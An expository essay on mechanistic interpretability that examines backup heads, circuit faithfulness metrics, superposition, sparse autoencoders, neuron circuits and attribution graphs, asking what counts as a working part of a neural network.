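In Gong and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together. Their method ranked the known backups far above most other heads, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact network scored 0.67. This comparison favours their method, because Wang and colleagues had also identified the backups by removing the name movers first. In a more convincing test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the original outputs of the heads their method had found, and the logit difference fell sharply.

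They also tested whether any equally severe disturbance would activate the backups. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 closest to the name movers in depth and in the effect of removing them. Removing these sets gave a score of only 0.40, so the response depends on which heads are missing. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that compensation in an image model also depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

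How the backups respond is less clear. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment on Pythia-410M in which the backup response grew as the researchers removed ten heads one by one, while suppression by other heads fell almost to zero. But when they cut only the direct connections from those heads to selected backups, the backups did not respond. At least some of the response must therefore depend on other routes through the network.

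### One circuit, many scores

The result of a removal also depends on how researchers carry it out. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices, including the size of the parts, the replacement value and whether to remove a whole node or only some of its connections. The seven earlier studies it compares each made a different combination of these choices.

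The researchers then retested the indirect-object circuit, which had kept 87 per cent of the original logit difference. Replacing outputs with those from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Scores also fell when they removed parts at every token instead of only at the tokens where the circuit does not use them. When they cut connections instead of whole nodes, the typical score rose well above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full network did. Yet this version best matches the original hypothesis, which specifies connections and tokens.

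The percentage also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full network has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. Dividing the averages gives 2 / 2.5, or 80 per cent. Dividing first gives 50 and 200 per cent, which average to 125 per cent. The circuit matches the network poorly on both prompts, but its errors partly cancel when averaged. Miller and colleagues found large variation of this kind between individual prompts, so the figure of 87 per cent does not mean that the circuit works almost as well as the network on every prompt.

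Some choices about how to remove a part change the question being tested. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer whose weights come from a written program, so its algorithm is known. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Swapping in its value from another input has no effect, but setting it to zero breaks the calculation. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit only if working out the position is part of the task. For the same reason, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for studies that include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and replacement with average values for studies that take this mechanism for granted.

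This last kind of dependence is compatible with Craver's account, which requires us to specify the phenomenon before looking for its parts. The effect of averaging percentages in a different order is harder to reconcile with the account, because it changes the score without changing the parts or the task.

### Do redundant parts excuse the test?

Povich and Craver treat mutual manipulability as sufficient but not necessary for being a working part, so the name movers can be working parts even though removing them has little effect. However, their view does not settle which of the many other heads with little effect are also parts.

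The backups also differ from ordinary redundant parts, such as two lamps that each light the same room whether or not the other is on, because a backup head changes what it does when the name movers are gone. The backups are clearly parts of the mechanism that completes the sentence in the damaged network. In the intact network, each is a part only to the extent that it contributes there, and several contribute very little.

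The claim that mutual manipulability is sufficient also needs a restriction. An ablation can put a network into a state that no text would produce, and the output may then change for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study. In one Pythia model, Rushing and Nanda found that setting a head to zero could raise the logit of the correct token even though the head had been supporting that token. Only rescaling could have caused this, because no other component came after the head. The head's activity varied with the text and removing it changed the output, but the ablation gave the wrong idea of what the head contributed.

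Activation patching with closely matched prompts avoids much of this difficulty because it gives the part a value it takes on real text. If a part only has to lie causally between input and output, the name mover heads qualify because they pass on the difference between the names, even if other heads can replace them. A suppressing unit also qualifies, although it makes the answer less likely.

Compensation is in one sense an artefact, because the backups take over only when an experimenter removes the name movers, which no prompt does. But training produced the connections that make compensation possible, and the tests with matched disturbances show that these connections are specific. The connections also make it harder to treat a single head as a separate unit. The effect of removing heads from either group depends on whether the other group is present, so experimenters have to test the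 two groups together as well as apart.

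## What are the smallest working parts: neurons or features?

The circuits described so far consist mainly of attention heads. The indirect-object circuit leaves out the MLPs, although GPT-2 small cannot do the task without them. To include the MLPs in a mechanism, we have to know what their working parts are. Neurons are the obvious candidate because they are the smallest units the designers defined that compute something by themselves, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

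### Neurons with several meanings

The InceptionV1 neuron for cat faces, car fronts and cat legs appears to respond to each of them separately rather than to a shape they all share. When Olah and colleagues generated images that excite the neuron strongly, the images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. Language models have such neurons too. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

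Researchers call neurons with several meanings polysemantic. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 produced short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model, but only 5,203 of the explanations, less than 2 per cent, each accounted for more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity. A better model or longer explanations might have captured more, so the figure is only a rough indication.

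Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that can't be examined separately.

InceptionV1 separates cars from dogs in one layer, then spreads its car feature over dog neurons in the next, so the mixing seems to be more than a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues think this saves neurons for more important tasks. A later layer can still distinguish which one is present, as long as a car and a dog don't appear together.

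### Three features in two dimensions

Olah's group used the term "superposition" for storing more features than there are dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that very small networks trained on artificial data store features this way.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If a network stores two features along the diagonals of the plane formed by two neurons' activations, both neurons respond to both features, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. No rotation can do this for three features in the same plane.

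The toy network compresses a list of feature strengths x into a shorter vector h, then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h extends in each of these directions, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For three equally common and equally important features in two dimensions, the best way to store all of them is as an equilateral triangle, with 120 degrees between any two directions:

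W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The overlap between two directions is cos 120° = −0.5. Elhage and colleagues call the effect of such an overlap interference. If b is zero and every active feature has a strength of 1, the network recovers these values:

| Active features | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
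| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. When two are active, each lowers the reading of the other, so both appear at half strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel out, and the network can't distinguish this from an input with no active features.

Superposition therefore helps only if features rarely occur together. The table compares the triangle with a network that gives each of the first two features its own dimension and always reads the third as zero. It shows the average squared error, summed over the three features, when each feature is present in a fraction p of inputs, independently of the others.

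| p | Triangle | Third feature dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

With rare features, the triangle's error is less than a tenth of the alternative's. With common ones, it is better to drop a feature.

Elhage and colleagues saw the same change in networks they trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, they stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, they stored all five as a pentagon. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, where interference does the least harm. Larger networks have much more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the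 number of dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear how much of the toy networks' behaviour carries over to real ones.

In "Toy Models of Superposition", Elhage and colleagues suggested that a network with superposition is a noisy imitation of a much larger network in which each feature has its own neuron. The smallest working parts would then be the neurons of this imaginary network. Their working definition of a feature was similar: a property of the input for which a sufficiently large network would reliably have a neuron. They admitted that this is slightly circular, but it implies that the list of features should stabilize as researchers study larger and larger models.

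### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the theory of superposition is right, the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream are a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small model that researchers train to find these directions. It takes an activation vector x and computes:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f usually has many more entries than x, but most of them are zero for any given input. Each entry is called a latent. The matching column of W_dec is the latent's direction, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. Training adjusts both matrices and both lists of constants to minimise:

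L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ, so the SAE learns to describe each vector with few latents. The directions must have length 1, since the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the activations smaller and the directions longer. Other SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the largest activations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its latents without being given a list of features to find. Researchers label a latent afterwards by reading the texts on which it is most active. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied this method to a transformer with a single layer. Anthropic's summary of the work reports that they broke down 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. These features were latents of the SAE, and the original network may or may not use the same units.

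### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues also noticed that the latents depend on the size of the dictionary. One latent responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, three latents replaced it, one each for letters, digits and encoded text, which is an example of feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a similar case in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, where one latent responded to words starting with a lower-case "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L". They consider such splits mostly harmless because both latents are easy to find and understand.

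Feature absorption is more troublesome. One Gemma latent seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S, but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. A latent specific to "short" was active instead.

The penalty on activity explains why. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" and "short" as perpendicular directions, s and t, so that its vector for the word "short" is s + t. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both at a strength of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the "short" latent instead points halfway between s and t, it can reconstruct the vector alone at a strength of √2, for a penalty of only 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the one with the lower penalty. The "starts with S" latent becomes inactive on "short" but remains active on other words.

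Chanin and colleagues confirmed that the "short" latent had taken over the information about the letter. The latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's was, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much. Removing it strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After they took the "starts with S" component out of the latent's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect.

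They also trained an SAE on artificial data with four features in perpendicular directions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they made one feature occur only with another, absorption appeared. Since the data had 50 dimensions for the four features, superposition was not the cause.

The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, several hundred in all, and found it more often in larger and sparser ones. The exact rates depend on thresholds they set by inspecting examples, and they think their measure misses many cases. Because of absorption, a researcher looking for circuits might ablate the "starts with S" latent, find that the model can still spell "short", and wrongly conclude that the feature doesn't matter, when another latent carries it.

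### Do larger dictionaries settle on one list?

Splitting and absorption might be faults of dictionaries that are still too small or badly tuned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined whether SAEs could in principle find a final list of features. They call units canonical if the list is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no entry can be divided further). They compared eight SAEs for the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, each twice as large as the one before. The table shows five of them.

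| Latents in the dictionary | Active on average | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The error keeps falling, although the number of active latents hardly changes after the first rows. The larger SAEs might be capturing new features or representing the same ones in finer detail.

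Leask and colleagues used a method they called stitching, adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one to test whether they carry new information. The reconstruction error falls if the added latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and rises if it duplicates information, because the reconstruction then includes that information twice. Trying every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted the latents by how closely their directions matched those in the smaller SAE. In GPT-2, they counted a latent as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

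By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete. Leask and colleagues could move in steps from the SAE with 768 latents to the one with 12,288 by adding novel latents and then exchanging groups of similar ones. On average, each step lowered the error. But the number of novel latents depends on the similarity threshold, which Leask and colleagues chose by exploring the data. They used 0.4 instead of 0.7 for two SAEs trained on Gemma.

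Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents from the smaller ones, as if they combined them. The penalty on active latents can also cause this. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and shape, needs two to describe a blue square. A dictionary of nine can have a latent for each combination and needs only one, but it then has no separate latents for "blue" or "square".

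To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, or "meta-SAE", to rebuild each of the first SAE's 49,152 directions from about four entries in a dictionary of 2,304. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby had parts for sports, Ireland and words starting with R. When they gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to, it was right in 73 per cent of 1,000 cases, against 20 per cent by chance.

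The ingredients also resembled the latents of ordinary small SAEs. Replacing them with the closest latents from such an SAE made the reconstruction only slightly worse. So latents that stand alone in a small SAE reappear as ingredients in a large one.

The evidence against completeness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" is not just the sum of its listed parts. But Leask and colleagues need only show that many latents in large dictionaries can be divided meaningfully, and the matching test supports this. Small dictionaries leave features out and large ones merge them, so no single size produces canonical units. This is also evidence against the idea that the list of features stabilises as networks grow, but it is indirect because a larger SAE is not a larger network.

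The study covers two language models and does not include very large SAEs. Leask and colleagues say they do not know whether canonical units exist, and they recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task. The result will be less troubling to anyone who doubts, as Williams and colleagues do, that a network has one true decomposition.

### Learning coarse and fine features together

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann helped to develop, are an attempt to avoid the choice of a single size. They are named after Russian nesting dolls. One SAE contains several dictionaries, each of which includes all the latents of the smaller ones, and each has to reconstruct the input by itself:

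L = Σₖ ‖x − x̂ₖ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here x̂ₖ is the reconstruction from the k-th dictionary alone. Suppose "starts with S" is in the small dictionary and "short" is only in the large one. If the "starts with S" latent is active on "short", the small dictionary reconstructs s but not t, which leaves a squared error of 1. If the latent is inactive, the small dictionary reconstructs neither and the error is 2. Absorption would still reduce the second term by 0.59λ, but it now increases the first by 1, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is greater than about 1.7. In reported experiments, Matryoshka SAEs showed less absorption than ordinary SAEs, but their reconstruction was slightly worse.

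The small dictionary tends to learn general features, and the larger ones add specific features. But the researchers choose the number and size of the dictionaries. They would get nested latents even from a network that has no levels of its own, so the nesting alone is not evidence that the network has levels.

### A kind is not a part

Papers on SAEs often refer to a "hierarchy" of features. Chanin and colleagues define one feature as the child of another if the first is never active without the second. For example, "dog" is a child of "animal", and "short" is a child of "starts with S". A tree of such features orders kinds of content, so "dog" comes under "animal" whatever network we use to recognise dogs.

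Craver's levels are about something else, namely whether one activity is a working part of another. The two are easy to confuse because of the double meaning of "feature". Williams and colleagues recommend the philosophers' distinction between content, which is the property represented, and its vehicle, which is whatever represents it inside the network. "Animal" and "dog" are related as contents. A mechanism relates vehicles, and the same tree of contents is compatible with very different mechanisms:

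- The network might detect an animal first and then use this result, along with the shape of the snout, to detect a dog. Detecting an animal would then be a working part of detecting a dog, so the more general feature would be at the lower mechanistic level.
- It might detect dogs, cats and horses separately and combine the results into "animal". Detecting a dog would then be a working part of detecting an animal. InceptionV1 does something like this when it detects dog heads facing left and right and then combines the two.
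- It might retrieve both features independently from the word "dog". Neither would then be part of the other.

The feature tree is the same in each case. To tell the cases apart, we would have to change the vehicle of one feature and see whether the other feature changes. Comparing latents at a single layer can't show this. All the GPT-2 latents that Leask and colleagues compared describe the same vector at the same point in the calculation, so none can contribute to another there.

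The dog-head detector in InceptionV1 illustrates the difference. It builds on earlier detectors for eyes, snouts and fur, so detecting a snout is a working part of detecting a dog's head. A network could detect dogs well without identifying beagles, even though a beagle is a kind of dog.

The ingredients of the Einstein latent are a more difficult case. "Scientist" is neither a kind of Einstein nor a physical part of him, but the network's vector for Einstein may well contain a "scientist" direction. That direction affects the network's computation only if later components respond to it. Chanin and colleagues' experiment on "short" shows how to test this. They removed the "starts with S" ingredient from the latent and found that the latent's effect on spelling disappeared. That ingredient is therefore a working part of the process that names the first letter, not of the "short" feature itself.

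### Neurons reconsidered

Researchers turned to SAEs partly because they believed circuits made of neurons were too large to be useful. Arora and colleagues challenged this belief using sentences that require subject-verb agreement. In Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 of the more than 400,000 MLP neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. These circuits were about as small and as faithful as circuits made of SAE latents.

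Two changes of method made the difference, and the first was in which numbers counted as neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream. The residual stream's space has no preferred axes, so there is little reason to expect any single coordinate to be meaningful. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations one step earlier, after the non-linear function has acted on each neuron separately. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

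The second change concerns how to find the important neurons. Patching hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would take too long, so researchers estimate the effects from slopes:

score = (v(x) − v(x′)) × slope

Here v(x) is the neuron's activation on one prompt, v(x′) is its activation on the paired prompt, and the slope is how much the logit difference changes per unit of v. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on "The parents" and 1 on "The parent", and the slope is 0.2, its score is 0.4.

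A slope at one point can be misleading, because the network does not respond in a straight line. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slopes at several points between the two activations. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which freezes certain quantities at their values on each prompt, including the attention weights and the scaling factors in the layer normalisations. This makes the calculation much closer to linear, so RelP needs one backward pass through the network, while their version of integrated gradients needed ten. They used the frozen version only to rank the neurons and tested the resulting circuits on the original network.

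For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of prompts to select neurons and 40 other pairs to test the circuit. Some of the sentences put another noun between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". When they selected neurons without paired prompts, MLP activations still did better than the other neuron-based choices. Further tests on two Gemma models supported their conclusions.

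Using neurons also avoids two practical problems with SAEs. Researchers have to train an SAE before they can use it, and it never reconstructs the activations perfectly, so a circuit made of latents may have to include the leftover error as an extra part that nobody can interpret.

The result shows that few neurons matter for this task, but not that each has a single meaning. A neuron that responds to both plural nouns and Korean text could belong to the circuit, because the test sentences contain no Korean. Neurons can therefore be polysemantic across all text and still form small circuits for one task. All the candidate parts were MLP neurons, so the attention heads ran as usual, just as the MLPs did in the tests of the indirect-object circuit. The comparison covers only a few types of short sentence and, for Llama, one set of SAEs.

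A small circuit can also be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues pruned the connections among the 1,000 most important neurons but still needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Which candidates pass the tests for a part?

Neurons meet the parthood condition because the network calculates their activations whenever it runs. The 200 neurons also seem relevant, since their activity helps the model choose between "is" and "are". But they don't have a simple role that stays the same from one task to the next.

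SAE latents more often have a role that we can describe in a few words, but it is less certain that they are parts of the network. Researchers compute them from the network's activations with the SAE's encoder, which the network does not run. A latent corresponds to a working part only if later components respond to the direction it measures. The experiment on "short" is evidence that they do so for one latent, but absorption shows that a latent's label can be a poor guide to where a feature has its effect.

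Neurons and features may both be at a low mechanistic level for the same behaviour without either being a level below the other. A neuron isn't made of features the way an MLP is made of neurons, and a direction across many neurons doesn't contain any whole neuron. For example, one description of subject-verb agreement could involve 200 neurons and another a similar number of latents, with no way to place either set inside the other.

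## How are thousands of parts grouped into a readable explanation?

Even a short prompt can involve hundreds or thousands of neurons or latents. To turn these into an explanation a person can follow, researchers usually group similar parts and describe how the groups interact.

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on one method for doing this. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from 2024. For a single prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which parts contributed to the next token and through which other parts.

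### Readable units in place of neurons

An SAE describes the vector at one point in the network. A transcoder imitates a calculation instead. It receives what an MLP receives and tries to produce what the MLP produces, using a large set of units of which few are active at a time. In the cross-layer version, a unit reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If xᵢ is the stream at layer i, the transcoder computes:

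uᵢ = JumpReLU(Eᵢ xᵢ)

ŷᵢ = D₁ᵢ u₁ + D₂ᵢ u₂ + … + Dᵢᵢ uᵢ

The list uᵢ holds the activations of layer i's units, and ŷᵢ approximates that layer's MLP output. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to bring ŷᵢ close to the real output in all layers while penalising unit activity. Ameisen and colleagues call the units features, since many respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a topic. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million units, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

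Transcoder units that write to many layers at once make the graphs shorter, because training merges some parts before a researcher groups anything. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer gave a path of length seven in which every unit stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version replaces this path with units in layer 1. It also leaves out an interaction in the layer-by-layer graph, where Copenhagen units activated a Denmark unit and the two kinds then kept strengthening each other. Ameisen and colleagues concede that if the original network also works that way, the shorter graph is unfaithful to it.

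Ameisen and colleagues replace all the MLPs with the transcoder and call the result a replacement model. They built one for an 18-layer research model, using a transcoder with 10 million units. They tested it only on tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, and its most likely next token matched the original's in 50 per cent of cases. Leaving out the easy tokens probably lowers the score. But the test also leaves out the original's mistakes, so we don't know how often the replacement would make the same ones.

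### From a prompt to a graph

A substitute that matches the network only half the time is a weak basis for explaining any given answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt. They add error nodes, which represent the difference between the MLPs' real outputs and the transcoder's approximation. An error node affects later nodes, but it has no inputs and nobody can interpret it. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation's scaling factors at their values on that prompt. The corrected version then gives exactly the network's output, but because it is constructed to do so, the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

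With attention and scaling frozen, each unit simply adds up its inputs and applies its threshold. An edge in the graph is the activation of the earlier unit times the weight of the connection. Suppose a unit that promotes the word "Austin" has a threshold of 1 and four inputs: a "Texas" unit, a "say a capital" unit, an opposing unit and an error node. In invented numbers:

3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 + 1 × (−0.4) + 0.3 = 2.2

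The "Austin" unit's activation is 2.2. Without the "Texas" unit, the sum would be 0.7, which is below the threshold, so the "Austin" unit would be inactive.

The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To prune it, the researchers ignore the signs of the edges and calculate what share of each node's input comes from each source. In the example, the inputs to the "Austin" unit have a total size of 3.0, and "Texas" supplies half. If "Austin" accounts for 40 per cent of the input to the final logit, then "Texas" has an influence of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 along this path. Its total influence is the sum over all paths. Pruning keeps the most influential nodes until they make up about 80 per cent of the influence of all nodes combined. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

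Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds arbitrary. The table shows how different thresholds changed the graph for one acronym. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that the graph accounts for.

| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness drops with every cut to the acronym circuit, so there is no obvious place to stop pruning. If the circuit had a sharp boundary, we would expect completeness to stay level until pruning reached that boundary and then collapse.

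### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a link between the two cities, or it might first identify the state as Texas and then find its capital.

Lindsey and colleagues labeled each unit in the pruned graph by looking at the texts that activate it, then merged units with related meanings into groups called supernodes. In the resulting diagram, the "Dallas" group activates a "Texas" group, and the word "capital" activates a "say a capital" group, which makes the model more likely to name some capital. Together, "Texas" and "say a capital" raise the probability of "Austin", partly through a "say Austin" group. A direct edge also connects "Dallas" to "say Austin", so the diagram contains a shortcut as well as the two-step path.

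The diagram describes the patched substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested whether it also held for Haiku itself. When they inhibited the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" group became less active, "say a capital" hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", Haiku answered with something other than a capital. Then they inhibited "Texas" and activated the "California" group, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

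The swap is the best of these tests, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't produce Sacramento. Some similar swaps, all to places that are not US states, had to be applied more strongly.

The inhibition tests provide weaker evidence than they appear to. The researchers set a group's units to negative multiples of their normal values, rather than to zero. Transcoder units never go below zero on their own, so no text would put the network in this state. The researchers also hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer, so up to that layer the direct effect of one group on the next must agree with the graph. Ameisen and colleagues say that such effects come "for free". The informative results are the effects after that layer, such as a change in the final answer. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect.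 The tests are stronger in one respect, because Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects and so could not fit the groups to the results.

As a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues removed every unit in the graphs for 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later units and those implied by the graphs. In a separate test, they disturbed the original network and the patched substitute in the same way. One layer later, the two responses had similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A two-step explanation like the Dallas one is therefore easier to trust than a long chain.

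### Why most prompts resist

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

Frozen attention is one of the main reasons a graph can leave part of the computation unexplained. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the next word should be "Sally", and an induction head would find it from the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph for Haiku only connects the earlier "Sally" with the answer "Sally". It shows what information attention moved but not why, which is the interesting question here. The same thing happens with multiple-choice questions, where the graph traces the answer "B" back to a unit for the correct option without showing how the model determined which option was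 correct.

Error nodes can also dominate a graph. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that Kamath's group has since extended attribution graphs to attention layers, but they object that the extension does not find working parts spread over several heads. Their own method divides the weights instead of the activations. It splits each weight matrix, including those of attention, into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece responds to a single direction in its input and writes along a single direction in its output, and the pieces in attention typically span several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues have applied the method only to a small language model with four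 layers and 67 million parameters. Researchers outside Anthropic can now make their own attribution graphs with the open-source library *circuit-tracer*.

### Who decides what belongs together?

In both Anthropic papers, the researchers group the units by hand, separately for each prompt. In one example, the model has to give the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three units respond to the word "Digital", each in different spellings and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues merged them because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym and all three units feed the same later nodes.

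Other groups are looser. The "Michael Jordan" group in a prompt about basketball includes units for other celebrities and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that could produce all the groups they needed. They call grouping somewhat subjective and did not measure the quality of their groups, leaving readers to judge it.

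Researchers need to group units because individual units are often too specific. In one check, they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no unit active on all of them. Each "say during" unit was active on only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders tended to have narrower units. The same splitting occurs in SAEs, and merging units by hand partly reverses it.

Inhibiting a whole group tests whether the group matters, but it can't show that every member belongs. Anthropic's researchers published an example in May 2026 on Transformer Circuits Thread, their website for such work. Two units in similar middle layers were active on the same word of a prompt, responded to similar texts about the colour green, and promoted similar words. By the usual criteria they belong together. Yet inhibiting one changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting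 the other did nothing. If the researchers had inhibited only the pair, they would have attributed the change to both units, even though inhibiting one was enough to cause it. The second unit might still be a backup, which a test of one unit at a time would miss.

Labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds numbers below 100, where they could test a unit on all 10,000 possible sums. Based on examples of text, they had labeled one unit as representing sums ending in 5. Testing it on every sum showed that it responds to adding a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9, which is only one of the ways to get a sum ending in 5. Units that deal with topics such as refusal can't be tested this completely, because nobody can list every possible input.

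Grouping by hand is also slow. The post *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* estimates that a single prompt takes an experienced person about two hours. It proposes grouping units by measured behaviour instead of presumed similarity. In the accompanying 2025 paper of the same name, 64 per cent of early-layer units carried over when the prompt named a different city, while late-layer units specialised in promoting particular outputs. The paper calls this a layerwise hierarchy, but it is a sequence of processing stages.

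Bushnaq and colleagues also have an automatic method, which merges pieces of the weights when this shortens the description of which pieces the network needs for each text. They rarely used it because they could usually interpret the pieces individually. The method considers only pieces that the network needs at the same token, so it could miss the link between the two halves of an induction mechanism, which act at different tokens.

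### Is a supernode a part or a label?

Researchers compute the transcoder's units from the network's activations, as they do with SAE latents; the network does not compute them. But the units write along directions that the network responds to, and the Sacramento experiment is good evidence that the directions in the "Texas" group represent which state the city is in. The group varies with the city in the prompt, and changing the group changes the answer, so it is reasonable to call it a working part of the network for this prompt.

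There is less reason to call a group a natural unit of the network. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a group to promote one another and to push later nodes the same way. This partly fits near decomposability, but they do not report whether links within groups are stronger than links between them. Units such as the three for "Digital" do similar jobs in parallel. As a group they have a role in the mechanism, but they are not a smaller mechanism themselves. Grouping them resembles putting the name movers of the indirect-object circuit in one class.

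Which units belong to a supernode also depends on the prompt. The differences between the three "Digital" units don't matter in an acronym, but they might in a sentence about watches. This is consistent with Craver's account, which assigns parts to one phenomenon at a time, but it means that a collection of supernode diagrams doesn't describe the model as a whole.

### A similar story from a different model's neurons

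Arora and colleagues repeated the capital-city study in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder. They wrote 50 questions of the same type and kept the neurons that contributed at least half a per cent of the combined value of the top five logits. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, written by language models, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups match the categories of Lindsey and colleagues.

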